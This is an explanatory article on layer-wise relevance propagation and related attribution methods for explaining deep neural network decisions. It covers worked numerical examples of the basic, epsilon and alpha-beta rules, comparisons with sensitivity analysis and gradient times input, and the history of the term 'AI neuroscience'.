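# Decomposing deep neural networks layer by layer to see what they have learned

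## What does it mean to take a neural network apart, and why is this called AI neuroscience?

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks label photographs, transcribe speech and, in the form of language models, write text. Their makers can inspect every number inside them, but nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a network labeled a particular photograph "rooster". Over the past decade and a half, researchers have developed methods for taking a trained network apart, layer by layer and connection by connection, and turning the result into pictures. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A group in Berlin published it in 2015, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) presented it to a wide audience. Some researchers call this kind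 of work AI neuroscience.

### The parts of a network

The basic part is the neuron, a computing unit with the name of a brain cell and very little of its complexity. It receives several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result. That result is the neuron's activation; a weight is the strength of one connection between two neurons. Suppose three neurons feed a fourth, and their activations are 2, 1 and 3. With weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2 the products are 1, −1 and 0.6, and the sum is 0.6. Most networks apply one more rule before the number moves on, and a common choice is to replace any negative sum by zero. Here 0.6 goes through unchanged. Had the second weight been −2, the sum would have been −0.4 and the activation zero. If $x_j$ stands for the activation of neuron $j$ in one layer, and $w_{jk}$ for the weight of its connection to neuron $k$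 in the next, then

$$x_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j x_j w_{jk}\Big).$$

(Real networks also add a constant to each sum, the bias, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

Neurons form layers. The lowest layer holds the input, which for a photograph is the colour values of its pixels, and every later layer computes its activations from those of the layer below. The top layer has one neuron for each possible answer, such as "rooster" or "volcano", and that neuron's activation is the answer's output score. A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities. The computation from pixels to scores is called the forward pass, and it uses only multiplication, addition and the replacement of negative numbers by zero.

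A convolutional network, the usual design for photographs, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it responds to a pattern in the corner just as it would in the middle. This produces a sheet of neurons, one for each position, that all respond to the same pattern. This sheet is called a channel, and a single layer may contain hundreds of them.

The weights are set during training, not by hand, by a program that repeatedly compares the network's answers with the known right ones and adjusts each weight a little to bring the two closer. AlexNet, which showed in 2012 what this approach could do with photographs, sorts them into categories as fine as Shih Tzu and Pomeranian (Nautilus, *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*). It has 8 layers and 60 million parameters, nearly all of them weights (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological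 and artificial neural networks*), and later networks are far larger.

What a network has learned is scattered across those weights. A feature, or property of the input that the network has learned to detect, may belong to one neuron or to a combination of many. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which Davide Castelvecchi wrote for Nature in October 2016, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compared this to asking where in the brain the first digit of a phone number is stored. He answered that it was probably in a bunch of synapses, not too far from the other digits. The usual phrase "black box" is therefore a little misleading, because all the weights can be inspected. They are hard to understand because there are so many and no single one means anything alone.

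A single neuron's answer is easy to take apart. In the example above, the sum of 0.6 is made up of 1 from the first input, −1 from the second and 0.6 from the third. A deep network is harder to decompose. Whether a neuron passes anything on depends on all its inputs together, so the effect of one pixel depends on the other pixels, and this dependence repeats at every layer. Samek and colleagues attribute the opacity of deep networks to this "nested non-linear structure". Because there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a deep network's decision, decomposing it requires a rule. The Berlin group's own summary, Fraunhofer HHI's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes the goal as a relevance for every pixel, meaning the pixel's contribution to the score. LRP calculates this by passing the score backwards through the network, one layer at a time, while keeping the total the same.

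### What a neuron detects, and why the network gave this answer

People who take a network apart may be asking either of two questions, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. The first is what a neuron has learned to detect, such as slanted edges or faces. The answer describes the network in general and holds for any photograph it is given. The second is why the network gave a particular answer for a particular photograph. That explanation concerns only the one photograph and draws on every neuron that was active for it.

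Samek and colleagues distinguish methods for understanding what a model has learned from techniques for explaining individual predictions, and the techniques they go on to present are all of the second kind. Their first example is a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster". The explanation is a heatmap, a copy of the picture in which each pixel is coloured according to its relevance to the prediction, and it highlights the bird's red comb and wattle. A viewer can see which parts of this photograph mattered, but not what any particular neuron in the middle of the network does. Activation maximisation computes an input that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible, which helps show what that neuron detects but doesn't explain why the network labelled a particular photograph as it did.

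We can't work out how much a neuron affects the network's output just from what it responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) mentions a neuron in a version of AlexNet that responds to both human and lion faces. Suppose this neuron is active for a photograph that the network labels "lion". It may have determined the label, or it may have had little effect because its onward connections to the "lion" score are weak.

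Barrett and colleagues review work in which Morcos and others silenced neurons in image networks and measured how far accuracy fell. Silencing a neuron that responded selectively to one class of object reduced accuracy about as much as silencing one with no clear preference. Another team looked only at the class that suffered most from each deletion and found a weak relationship between selectivity and importance, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons were critical for their class, but many were unimportant. What a neuron detects is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters on average, and a poorer guide to whether it matters for a single photograph.

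### The case for explanation

Samek and colleagues give four reasons for wanting explanations: to check a system, to improve it, to learn from it and to comply with the law. Checking is the strongest reason, and they illustrate it with a medical example. A model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia learned that asthmatic patients with heart problems were at much lower risk than healthy people. Any doctor would recognise this as backwards, since both conditions make recovery harder. The pattern was in the data because most of these patients had been under strict medical supervision, which reduced deaths among them. If a hospital had used the model to decide on treatment, it would have withheld the care that had been keeping such patients alive, and more of them would have died. An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the fault, because the prediction would have been correct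 on new records from the same hospitals.

The asthma case is a weaker argument for heatmaps than it looks. Samek and colleagues took it from *Intelligible Models for Healthcare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues about models simple enough for a doctor to read directly. The case shows why someone should look inside a model, but it doesn't show that a heatmap of a deep network would have revealed the asthma rule.

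One argument for looking inside a model is that it helps developers improve it, because they can find its weaknesses and the biases in its data more easily when they can see what it relies on. Samek and colleagues add that two models may classify equally well but base their decisions on quite different features, in which case accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Their example of learning from a system is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They believe professionals have since adopted strategies like its 37th move in the second game, which startled experts and decided the game. This is an odd example, because players could study the move on the board without looking inside the network. A better example comes from the sciences. A physicist or chemist who trains a network to predict some quantity usually wants the law behind it, and a good prediction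 does not supply that law. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist at Google, complained in the Scientific American article that the knowledge "gets baked into the network, rather than into us".

The legal argument is that courts will have to assign responsibility when a system makes a wrong decision, and that a person refused a loan by a bank may want to know why. In 2017, Samek and colleagues wrote that the European Union had already adopted a "right to explanation" for such cases. This was an interpretation of the law, based on a 2016 paper by Goodman and Flaxman. It doesn't specify what would count as an explanation, so it is unclear whether a coloured picture of the applicant's data would be enough.

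Not everyone agreed that explanation is so necessary. Baldi pointed out to Castelvecchi that people trust their own brains all the time without knowing how they work, and the mathematician Stéphane Mallat observed that a doctor can give some reasons for a diagnosis but cannot put twenty years of training into words. Even the Berlin researchers Samek and Müller conceded in their 2019 follow-up, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that consumer electronics and online translation can do without transparency as long as the systems perform well enough. The demand for explanation therefore rises with the harm a mistake could do, which is why the examples come so often from medicine.

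### The history of the name

The comparison with neuroscience is older than the name "AI neuroscience". In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee when the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He later tested the network's responses to different images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the road's direction, and the bridge disrupted this. In the Scientific American article, which opens with this story, Castelvecchi writes that AI researchers were now following Pomerleau's example and "doing the equivalent of neuroscience" on their networks. Jeff Clune, then a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, remarked in the same article that the people who make these networks understand them no better than they understand a human brain.

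Clune's laboratory did much of the work that best fits the name "AI neuroscience", together with Jason Yosinski, then at Cornell, and Clune's doctoral student Anh Nguyen. In NVIDIA's *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, an undated interview, the three describe how they computed a picture of what each neuron in a network responds to. They also built a toolbox that displays every neuron's activation live, so an experimenter can hold an object up to a webcam and watch one neuron react.

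Nguyen's 2017 dissertation is titled *AI Neuroscience: Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, according to the list of Nguyen's publications at ProQuest. It later won Wyoming's award for the outstanding dissertation of 2018, according to *Jeff Clune CV*. It is uncertain whether Nguyen coined the phrase, because its first use has not been established. The catalogue entry gives no month, and journalists were covering the group's work in the same year. Yosinski was still using the term in a 2019 talk, quoted in Samsung Next's *How Uber is using AI to study neural networks*: "It's really a new field — AI neuroscience."

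The Berlin group's 2017 paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, does not contain the phrase "AI neuroscience", although one of its authors, Müller, knew neuroscience well. He directed a neurotechnology centre in Berlin and worked on brain-computer interfaces, according to the biographies printed with the paper in the International Telecommunication Union's journal. Müller and Samek, also of the Berlin group, helped to edit the book in which the 2019 survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune appeared.

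The similar term NeuroAI has no single definition, according to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, but one of its main senses is the use of artificial networks as models of the brain. AI neuroscience instead studies the network for its own sake. Terms borrowed from neuroscience have spread among AI researchers. At an AI workshop at New York University in March 2023, speakers talked of "ablation", the neuroscientist's term for making lesions, and of "probing", as if with electrodes. A visitor could have mistaken the event for a neuroscience conference, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*

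### The cat and the network

The comparison with neuroscience goes back to an experiment in the late 1950s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed an electrode in a cat's primary visual cortex, the area where visual signals first reach the cortex, and recorded the firing of single cells while the cat looked at images on a screen. By chance, they found that one cell fired when a change of slides moved a faint line of shadow across the picture. The cell turned out to respond to lines and edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call the input that excites a cell most its preferred stimulus. Nguyen and colleagues recount that later researchers used the same technique to find cells further along the visual pathway whose preferred stimuli are more complicated, such as faces, and even one particular actress, Halle Berry.

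Image networks have a similar order. According to Barrett and colleagues, who compare the two kinds of network, neurons in the early layers respond to edges, those in the middle layers to textures, and those at the top to whole objects. The designers of convolutional networks took inspiration from the visual system, which makes the likeness less surprising. The likeness is also incomplete, because for many neurons in the middle layers, nobody can describe the preferred stimulus in words.

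Researchers have far more access to an artificial network than physiologists have to a brain. A physiologist can record from hundreds of cells at once, but knows few of the connections between them and can remove a single cell only with great difficulty. Someone who studies an artificial network has the activation of every neuron for any input, the exact weight of every connection, and a record of every training example. They can delete a neuron, note the effect, restore it and try the next one. They can also repeat an input and get the same activations each time, whereas an animal's neural responses vary between repetitions.

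Such differences change the methods that researchers borrow. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted two techniques from electroencephalography, the recording of brain activity through the scalp. Neuroscientists average the brain's response over many repetitions of a stimulus to reduce noise. A trained network's responses have no noise of that sort, so Krug instead averaged over different inputs, such as many speakers making the same sound, to remove what was peculiar to each voice. Coloured maps of the scalp were harder to adapt, because position on the scalp is meaningful but the order of neurons within a layer usually is not. Krug had to create a layout that placed neurons with similar activity next to one another. The method determines which neurons appear close together in such a picture, so their positions do not show the network's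 anatomy.

It is also unclear how well the borrowed tools work in neuroscience itself. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analyses find what they are meant to find, and proposes testing them on artificial networks, where an experimenter can observe and manipulate everything. On this view, AI researchers cannot yet treat a method's use in neuroscience as evidence that it works.

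Complete access to a neural network has not brought complete understanding, as Barrett and colleagues concede, but it does allow methods that could not be used on the cat. With one electrode, Hubel and Wiesel could find out which stimuli a cell responded to most strongly. They could not trace a single act of recognition back from cell to cell, because they did not know the strength of every connection along the way. LRP uses those connection strengths to trace decisions in an artificial network. The name "AI neuroscience" therefore suits the study of single neurons better than the tracing of decisions.

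## How is one decision traced back through the layers to the input?

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for neural networks and for an older type of image classifier that counts small visual patterns. LRP works on a trained network and doesn't require labels for individual pixels. The user needs access to the weights and activations, and must choose a rule for dividing relevance, a choice that matters a good deal.

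### From the output score to the pixels

The program first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores the activation of every neuron. The user then picks the score to explain. For a photograph that the network labels "rooster", this is normally the score of the "rooster" neuron before its conversion into a probability. That neuron starts with a relevance equal to its score, and every other output neuron starts with zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that when the network has made a mistake, it can be more useful to start from the right answer. The heatmap then shows which pixels supported that answer.

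The program now moves down one layer. In the forward pass, neuron $j$ supplied the product $x_j w_{jk}$ (its activation times the weight of the connection) to neuron $k$ above it, and $k$ added up all the products it received. On the way back, $k$ divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to those products:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k,\qquad R_j=\sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

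Here $R_k$ is the relevance of the upper neuron, which the program has already computed, and $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ is the part of it that goes to neuron $j$. The numerator is what $j$ supplied to $k$, and the denominator is the total supplied by all the neurons below $k$, with $j'$ running over them. A neuron usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, so its own relevance $R_j$ is the sum of the parts it receives from them. The program repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

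A neuron gets a large share if it was strongly active and has a strong connection to the layer above. Samek and colleagues explain that both should count because a high activation may mean that some feature, such as the rooster's comb, is present in the photograph, but only the weights reflect whether the network uses that feature to reach its answer.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero, needs no rule of its own. A neuron whose activation was zero contributed nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance. A neuron with a positive activation passes its relevance down as if the ReLU were not there. Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the image by keeping only the largest activation in each small patch. Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the neuron with that largest activation. Montavon, Samek and Müller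 (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, recommend dividing it among all the neurons in the patch in proportion to their activations.

Through all of this the total should stay the same. If $i$ runs over the pixels, $j$ and $k$ over the neurons of two higher layers, and $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the score that the network gave to the input $\mathbf{x}$, then

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\dots=\sum_k R_k=\sum_j R_j=\dots=\sum_i R_i.$$

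This is the conservation requirement. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out, so the current entering the circuit equals the current leaving it. Similarly, if every neuron passes down exactly the relevance it received, the pixels' relevance adds up to the score. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by these requirements rather than by a single formula, so several different rules count as LRP. The formula above is the simplest of them and is usually called the basic rule or LRP-0.

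To make the heatmap, the program turns the relevances into colours. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three input values (red, green and blue), and their relevances can be added together. In the heatmap, red usually stands for positive relevance, or evidence for the answer, and blue for negative relevance, or evidence against it. For their older type of classifier, Bach and colleagues divided all the values by the largest one in the picture, so the strongest pixel always had the full colour, even if the score was low and the evidence weak. To compare strengths between images, they suggest dividing by the largest value in the whole set.

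### A worked example

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Let the inputs be $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$. The hidden neurons are

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2)=1,$$

and the output score is $f=2h_1-h_2=5$.

The output neuron has a relevance of 5. It received $2\times 3=6$ from $h_1$ and $-1$ from $h_2$, which add up to 5, so $h_1$ gets $\tfrac{6}{5}\times 5=6$ and $h_2$ gets $\tfrac{-1}{5}\times 5=-1$. The relevance of $h_2$ is negative because $h_2$ lowered the score.

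The next step divides $h_1$'s relevance of 6 between the inputs. $h_1$ received 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so a third of the relevance, 2, goes to $x_1$, and the other 4 goes to $x_2$. The same step divides $h_2$'s relevance of $-1$. $h_2$ received 2 from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$, which sum to 1, so $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{2}{1}\times(-1)=-2$ and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac{-1}{1}\times(-1)=+1$.

| Connection | Contribution in the forward pass | Relevance on the way back |
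|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ to $f$ | 6 | 6 |
| $h_2$ to $f$ | −1 | −1 |
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 2 | 4 |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 2 | −2 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | −1 | 1 |

The relevance each input received adds up to $2-2=0$ for $x_1$ and $4+1=5$ for $x_2$. The total is 5 in every layer, as it should be.

In the last line of the table, $x_2$ has a negative weight but receives positive relevance. This is because $h_2$ lowers the score and $x_2$ reduces $h_2$, so $x_2$ raises the score through this connection.

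The zero for $x_1$ is more troublesome because $x_1$ has two effects that cancel, +2 through $h_1$ and −2 through $h_2$. A heatmap of this decision would leave $x_1$ blank, and a viewer would probably conclude that the network had ignored it. The two effects are visible only when the connections are examined separately. Montavon and colleagues recommend a version of this for larger networks, which they call filtering. The program follows only the relevance that passes through one chosen neuron, which separates parts of the explanation that the finished heatmap mixes together.

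Removing an input can also change the score even if its relevance is zero. If $x_1$ were 0 instead of 1, $h_1$ would fall to 2, the sum in $h_2$ would be $-1$, which ReLU turns into 0, and the score would be 4, one point lower. The basic rule cannot account for this change because it uses the network's current state, in which $h_2$ is switched on, whereas $h_2$ would switch off as $x_1$ fell to 0.

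Conservation alone does little to determine how much relevance each input should get, so a heatmap may add up correctly and still have the wrong value at every pixel. Giving each input 2.5, for example, would also conserve the total. Bach and colleagues make the same point with a rule that splits relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. Applied to the output neuron here, the rule would give $h_1$ six sevenths of the 5, or about 4.29, and $h_2$ the remaining 0.71. The sum is right, but $h_2$ appears to have supported a score that it actually reduced.

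### The epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule

The basic rule has an obvious weak point, which is the division. Suppose a neuron receives 100 from one neighbour and $-99.9$ from another. Its sum is only 0.1, and the two shares come out at 1,000 and $-999$ times the relevance the neuron had to divide. If the sum is exactly zero, the fraction has no value at all. The epsilon rule adds a small number $\epsilon$ (the Greek letter epsilon) to the bottom of the fraction:

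$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{x_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'k}+\epsilon}\,R_k.$$

The other symbols mean the same as before. Samek and colleagues wrote the rule this way in 2017. In the original version, Bach and colleagues add $\epsilon$ when the sum is positive and subtract it when the sum is negative. This is safer because adding a positive number to a slightly negative sum would bring it closer to zero.

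However, the stabiliser $\epsilon$ absorbs some relevance at each neuron. With $\epsilon=0.5$ at every layer of the small network, $x_1$ gets 0.35 and $x_2$ gets 3.72, for a total of 4.07 instead of 5. $h_1$, whose sum is 3, passes down 3/3.5 of its relevance, or 86 percent, while $h_2$, whose sum is 1, passes down only 67 percent. Because of this difference, the two effects of $x_1$ no longer cancel, and it ends up with a little positive relevance. As $\epsilon$ grows, the relevance that reaches the input shrinks toward zero.

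Researchers often want some of this damping. A neuron with a small sum has received either little evidence or contradictory evidence, and the epsilon rule keeps such neurons from adding noise to the explanation. Epsilon was introduced to prevent division by zero, but its size also changes the result. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the rule to a network that works with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather research. It uses $\epsilon=0.1$, which it describes as relatively large, and attributes the smoother division of relevance to this value.

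The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation in another way, by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'}(x_{j'}w_{j'k})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(x_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'}(x_{j'}w_{j'k})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

The plus sign outside a bracket means that a positive product keeps its value and a negative one becomes zero. The minus sign means the reverse. The first fraction is thus $j$'s share of everything that pushed neuron $k$ up, and the second is its share of everything that held $k$ down. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the two kinds of evidence. Each fraction adds up to 1 over all the neurons below, so $k$ hands down $\alpha-\beta$ times its relevance, and the condition that this difference equals 1 keeps the total the same. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign in the middle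 and the condition $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign.)

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, only positive contributions count. In the small network, the output neuron gives all of its relevance of 5 to $h_1$ and nothing to $h_2$. Then $h_1$ divides the 5 in the ratio 1 to 2, so $x_1$ gets 1.67 and $x_2$ gets 3.33.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 | 5 | 5 |
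| Epsilon rule, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 0.35 | 3.72 | 4.07 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

The network, the input and the score are the same in each row. Under the basic rule $x_1$ contributed nothing, and with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ it contributed a third of the score. Both rules conserve the total, so conservation doesn't show which is right. The results differ because the alpha-beta rule left out everything that passed through $h_2$, including a negative contribution from $x_1$ and a positive one from $x_2$. With this setting, an explanation of a positive score never contains negative relevance, so a heatmap with no blue doesn't show that there was no evidence against the answer.

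Other settings bring the negative evidence back. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, report that $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ gives sharp, "nice-looking" heatmaps for a wide range of networks. But this setting can break conservation. In the small network, the output neuron gives 10 to $h_1$ and $-5$ to $h_2$, which correctly adds up to the score of 5. But $h_1$ has no negative inputs, so its second fraction is zero divided by zero. If the program counts that fraction as zero, there is no negative share to balance the doubled positive share. $h_1$ then passes down 20 instead of 10, and the inputs receive 15 in total instead of 5. This will rarely happen in a layer with hundreds of connections per neuron, but the programmer has to deal with it.

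### Sensitivity analysis and the rooster

Sensitivity analysis is a simpler way to score the parts of an input, and Samek and colleagues used it in 2017 as the comparison for LRP. It measures how much the score would change if one input changed very slightly:

$$R_i=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The expression between the bars is a partial derivative, the change in $f$ per unit change in $x_i$ while all the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the inputs. The bars remove any minus sign, so the result doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the score. Some researchers square the derivative instead.

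In the small network, raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 raises $h_1$ to 3.1 and lowers $h_2$ to 0.95, so the score rises from 5 to 5.25, or 2.5 per unit of $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $h_1$ to 3.1 and $h_2$ to 1.2, and the score stays at 5. Sensitivity analysis therefore gives 0 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$. These values do not add up to the score, and sensitivity analysis is not designed to make them do so.

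Sensitivity and contribution are easiest to tell apart in a model with no hidden neurons, which Samek and colleagues use as an example in their 2016 paper. The model's score is a sum of inputs times weights. An input's contribution is $x_iw_i$, the term it adds to the sum. Its sensitivity is the size of $w_i$, which is the same for every photograph. If the input is a wheel detector with a large weight, sensitivity analysis will mark it as important even in a photograph without wheels, because adding a wheel would change the score. Montavon and colleagues explain the difference using a photograph of a car. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make it more or less a car, while contributions show what makes it a car.

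One example in the 2017 paper is a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. According to Samek and colleagues, sensitivity analysis would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and probably raise the score. But the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. LRP marks the red comb and the wattle, which are visible in the photograph and support the network's answer.

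The argument about the flowers explains sensitivity well but is weaker as evidence, because it is a thought experiment and Samek and colleagues say only that the score would "most probably" go up. The 2016 paper has a better example, in which the researchers computed both heatmaps for a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis gave high values to the empty street, where extra motorbike-like shapes would raise the score, while LRP picked out the parts that looked like a scooter. But a heatmap may look sensible to people without matching what the network did, which is why the tests of heatmaps matter.

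### Gradient times input

Another way to use the gradient, besides sensitivity analysis, is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input, giving $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In the small network this is $1\times 0=0$ for $x_1$ and $2\times 2.5=5$ for $x_2$, the same as the basic rule gave. Gradient times input and the basic rule agree in any network whose only non-linear step is ReLU.

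The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the relevance of every neuron in some layer equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, so that $R_k=x_k\,\partial f/\partial x_k$. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is $f$ and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. If the neurons have no biases, the sum at the bottom of the basic rule is just the activation $x_k$ of an active neuron. It cancels:

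$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{x_jw_{jk}}{x_k}\,x_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}=x_j\sum_k w_{jk}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}=x_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The sums run over the active neurons. The last step follows from the chain rule, because a small change in $x_j$ changes each active neuron above it by $w_{jk}$ times as much, and each of those neurons in turn changes the score. Neurons with a negative sum add nothing to either side, because they have no relevance and a very small change does not activate them. So if the result holds for one layer, it also holds for the layer below, and so on down to the input.

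*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves this for the epsilon rule with a negligible $\epsilon$, and credits two groups, Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues, with proving it in 2016. The result also shows that the division in the basic rule is less of a problem than it appears. In the example of 100 and $-99.9$, the shares are enormous, but the neuron's activation is only 0.1, so its relevance is also small and offsets them. For this reason, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) recommends computing the rule as gradient times input, which avoids both the division and the need to choose an $\epsilon$.

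The equality also weakens the rooster example somewhat. Under the basic rule, the size of a pixel's relevance is its sensitivity times the size of its value. If the yellow flowers have a high sensitivity, the basic rule will also give them a large relevance, positive or negative, unless their values are close to zero. Multiplying by the input solves the problem of the missing wheel, where the value is zero, but a flower that covers part of a bird is present in the photograph. If a heatmap leaves the flowers out, something other than the basic rule must be the reason. When Samek, Arras and colleagues later worked through a rooster photograph, they used the epsilon rule only for the last two layers and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ for the convolutional layers below.

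A drawback of multiplying by the input is that an input of zero always gets a relevance of zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes this as an implicit zero reference. If black is coded as 0, the basic rule gives black pixels no relevance, even if the network recognised the object by its black outline. If 0 stands for the average colour of the training photographs, pixels of that colour get no relevance instead. Part of what a heatmap shows may therefore depend on how the pixel colours were coded.

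### Biases

The proof above left out biases, the constants that real networks add to each neuron's sum. Suppose $h_1$ in the small network has a bias of 1. Then $h_1=1+2+1=4$, and the score is $2\times 4-1=7$. The output neuron passes 8 back to $h_1$ and $-1$ to $h_2$. The 8 then has to be divided between the two inputs to $h_1$, although they contribute only 3 of its 4 units.

One option is to count the bias as if it were another input. It supplied a quarter of the sum, so it takes 2 of the 8, leaving 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. After adding the relevance from $h_2$, which has not changed, $x_1$ has 0 and $x_2$ has 5, the same as before. The pixels of a heatmap would add up to 5 although the score is 7. The missing 2 belongs to the bias and has no place in the picture. Bach and colleagues give the general formula. If $z_k$ is the whole sum of neuron $k$ and $b_k$ is its bias, the neurons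 below receive

$$R_k\left(1-\frac{b_k}{z_k}\right).$$

When the sum is positive, a neuron passes less relevance to the layer below than it received if its bias is positive, and more if its bias is negative. Negative biases can therefore make the total relevance of the inputs exceed the score.

The other option is to leave the bias out of the denominator, as the formulas in the 2017 paper do. Then $h_1$ divides all 8 among its inputs, and $x_1$ ends with 0.67 and $x_2$ with 6.33. The total is 7 again. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ now get credit for the bias, which the network adds whatever their values are, and the result no longer equals gradient times input, which is still 0 and 5. In a network with biases, the basic rule can conserve the score or match gradient times input, but in general it can't do both.

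For this reason, the conservation equation is only approximately true of most networks in use. Samek and colleagues write it with an approximation sign. Arras and colleagues note that it holds exactly only if every bias is zero, and they suggest setting all the biases to zero to test the code. If the relevances still do not add up to the score, the code has a mistake. Montavon and colleagues advise people to train networks with zero or negative biases if they intend to explain them with LRP, but this does not help someone who has to explain a network that is already trained.

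### What was new in LRP

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as quite different from a gradient method. They wrote that derivatives at the input in question were "not useful for achieving our aim", since a derivative describes how the score would change and has no direct relationship to the score itself. This is a fair objection to sensitivity analysis, but in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying each derivative by its input value gives products that add up to the score. For the most common kind of network, the simplest form of LRP was this same calculation, which any deep-learning library could do with its ordinary gradient function and one multiplication.

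Ancona and colleagues trace gradient times input to the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, which proposed it to sharpen heatmaps. LRP had appeared a year earlier, so it would be unfair to conclude that the Berlin group had merely renamed a known technique. Montavon and colleagues do, however, credit the idea of sending a score backwards through a network under a conservation rule to Landecker and colleagues, who used it in 2013 to explain a different kind of layered network.

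In networks that do not use ReLU, the basic rule and the gradient can give different results, and LRP's are not always better. Some networks use a sigmoid, a smooth curve that maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero to 0.5. A sigmoid neuron can therefore have a sum close to zero and still pass on a sizeable activation, so the denominator of the fraction can be tiny while the relevance is not. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful results in such networks because the relevance was concentrated on a few inputs. They did not see this problem when a sum of zero produced an activation of zero.

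LRP's more lasting contribution is the freedom to choose the rule. Bach and colleagues could apply it to classifiers with abrupt jumps, where no gradient exists, and Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* lists later extensions to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, and to k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups. Within ordinary networks, the alpha-beta rule gives results that the plain gradient does not, as the small network showed. The rule is still related to the gradient. Arras and colleagues prove that the version with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ equals gradient times input if the program changes the derivatives during the backward pass so that only positive contributions pass. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) treats LRP rules in general as modified gradients of this kind.

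LRP is fast because its rules share a common form. Montavon and colleagues show that a program can handle each layer in four steps: compute the sums, divide the relevance by them, send the results back through a deep learning library's gradient function, and multiply by the activations. According to Samek, Arras and colleagues, a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second this way.

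The modifications matter most in deep networks. Samek, Arras and colleagues concede that the basic rule closely follows the gradient and gives noisy heatmaps when a network is deep and complex, because the gradient then changes erratically between very similar inputs. They would keep the basic rule for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image network. In the layers below, where most of the tracing happens, the heatmap depends on which modification the user chose and how well justified that choice was.

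## Why these rules for dividing relevance and not others?

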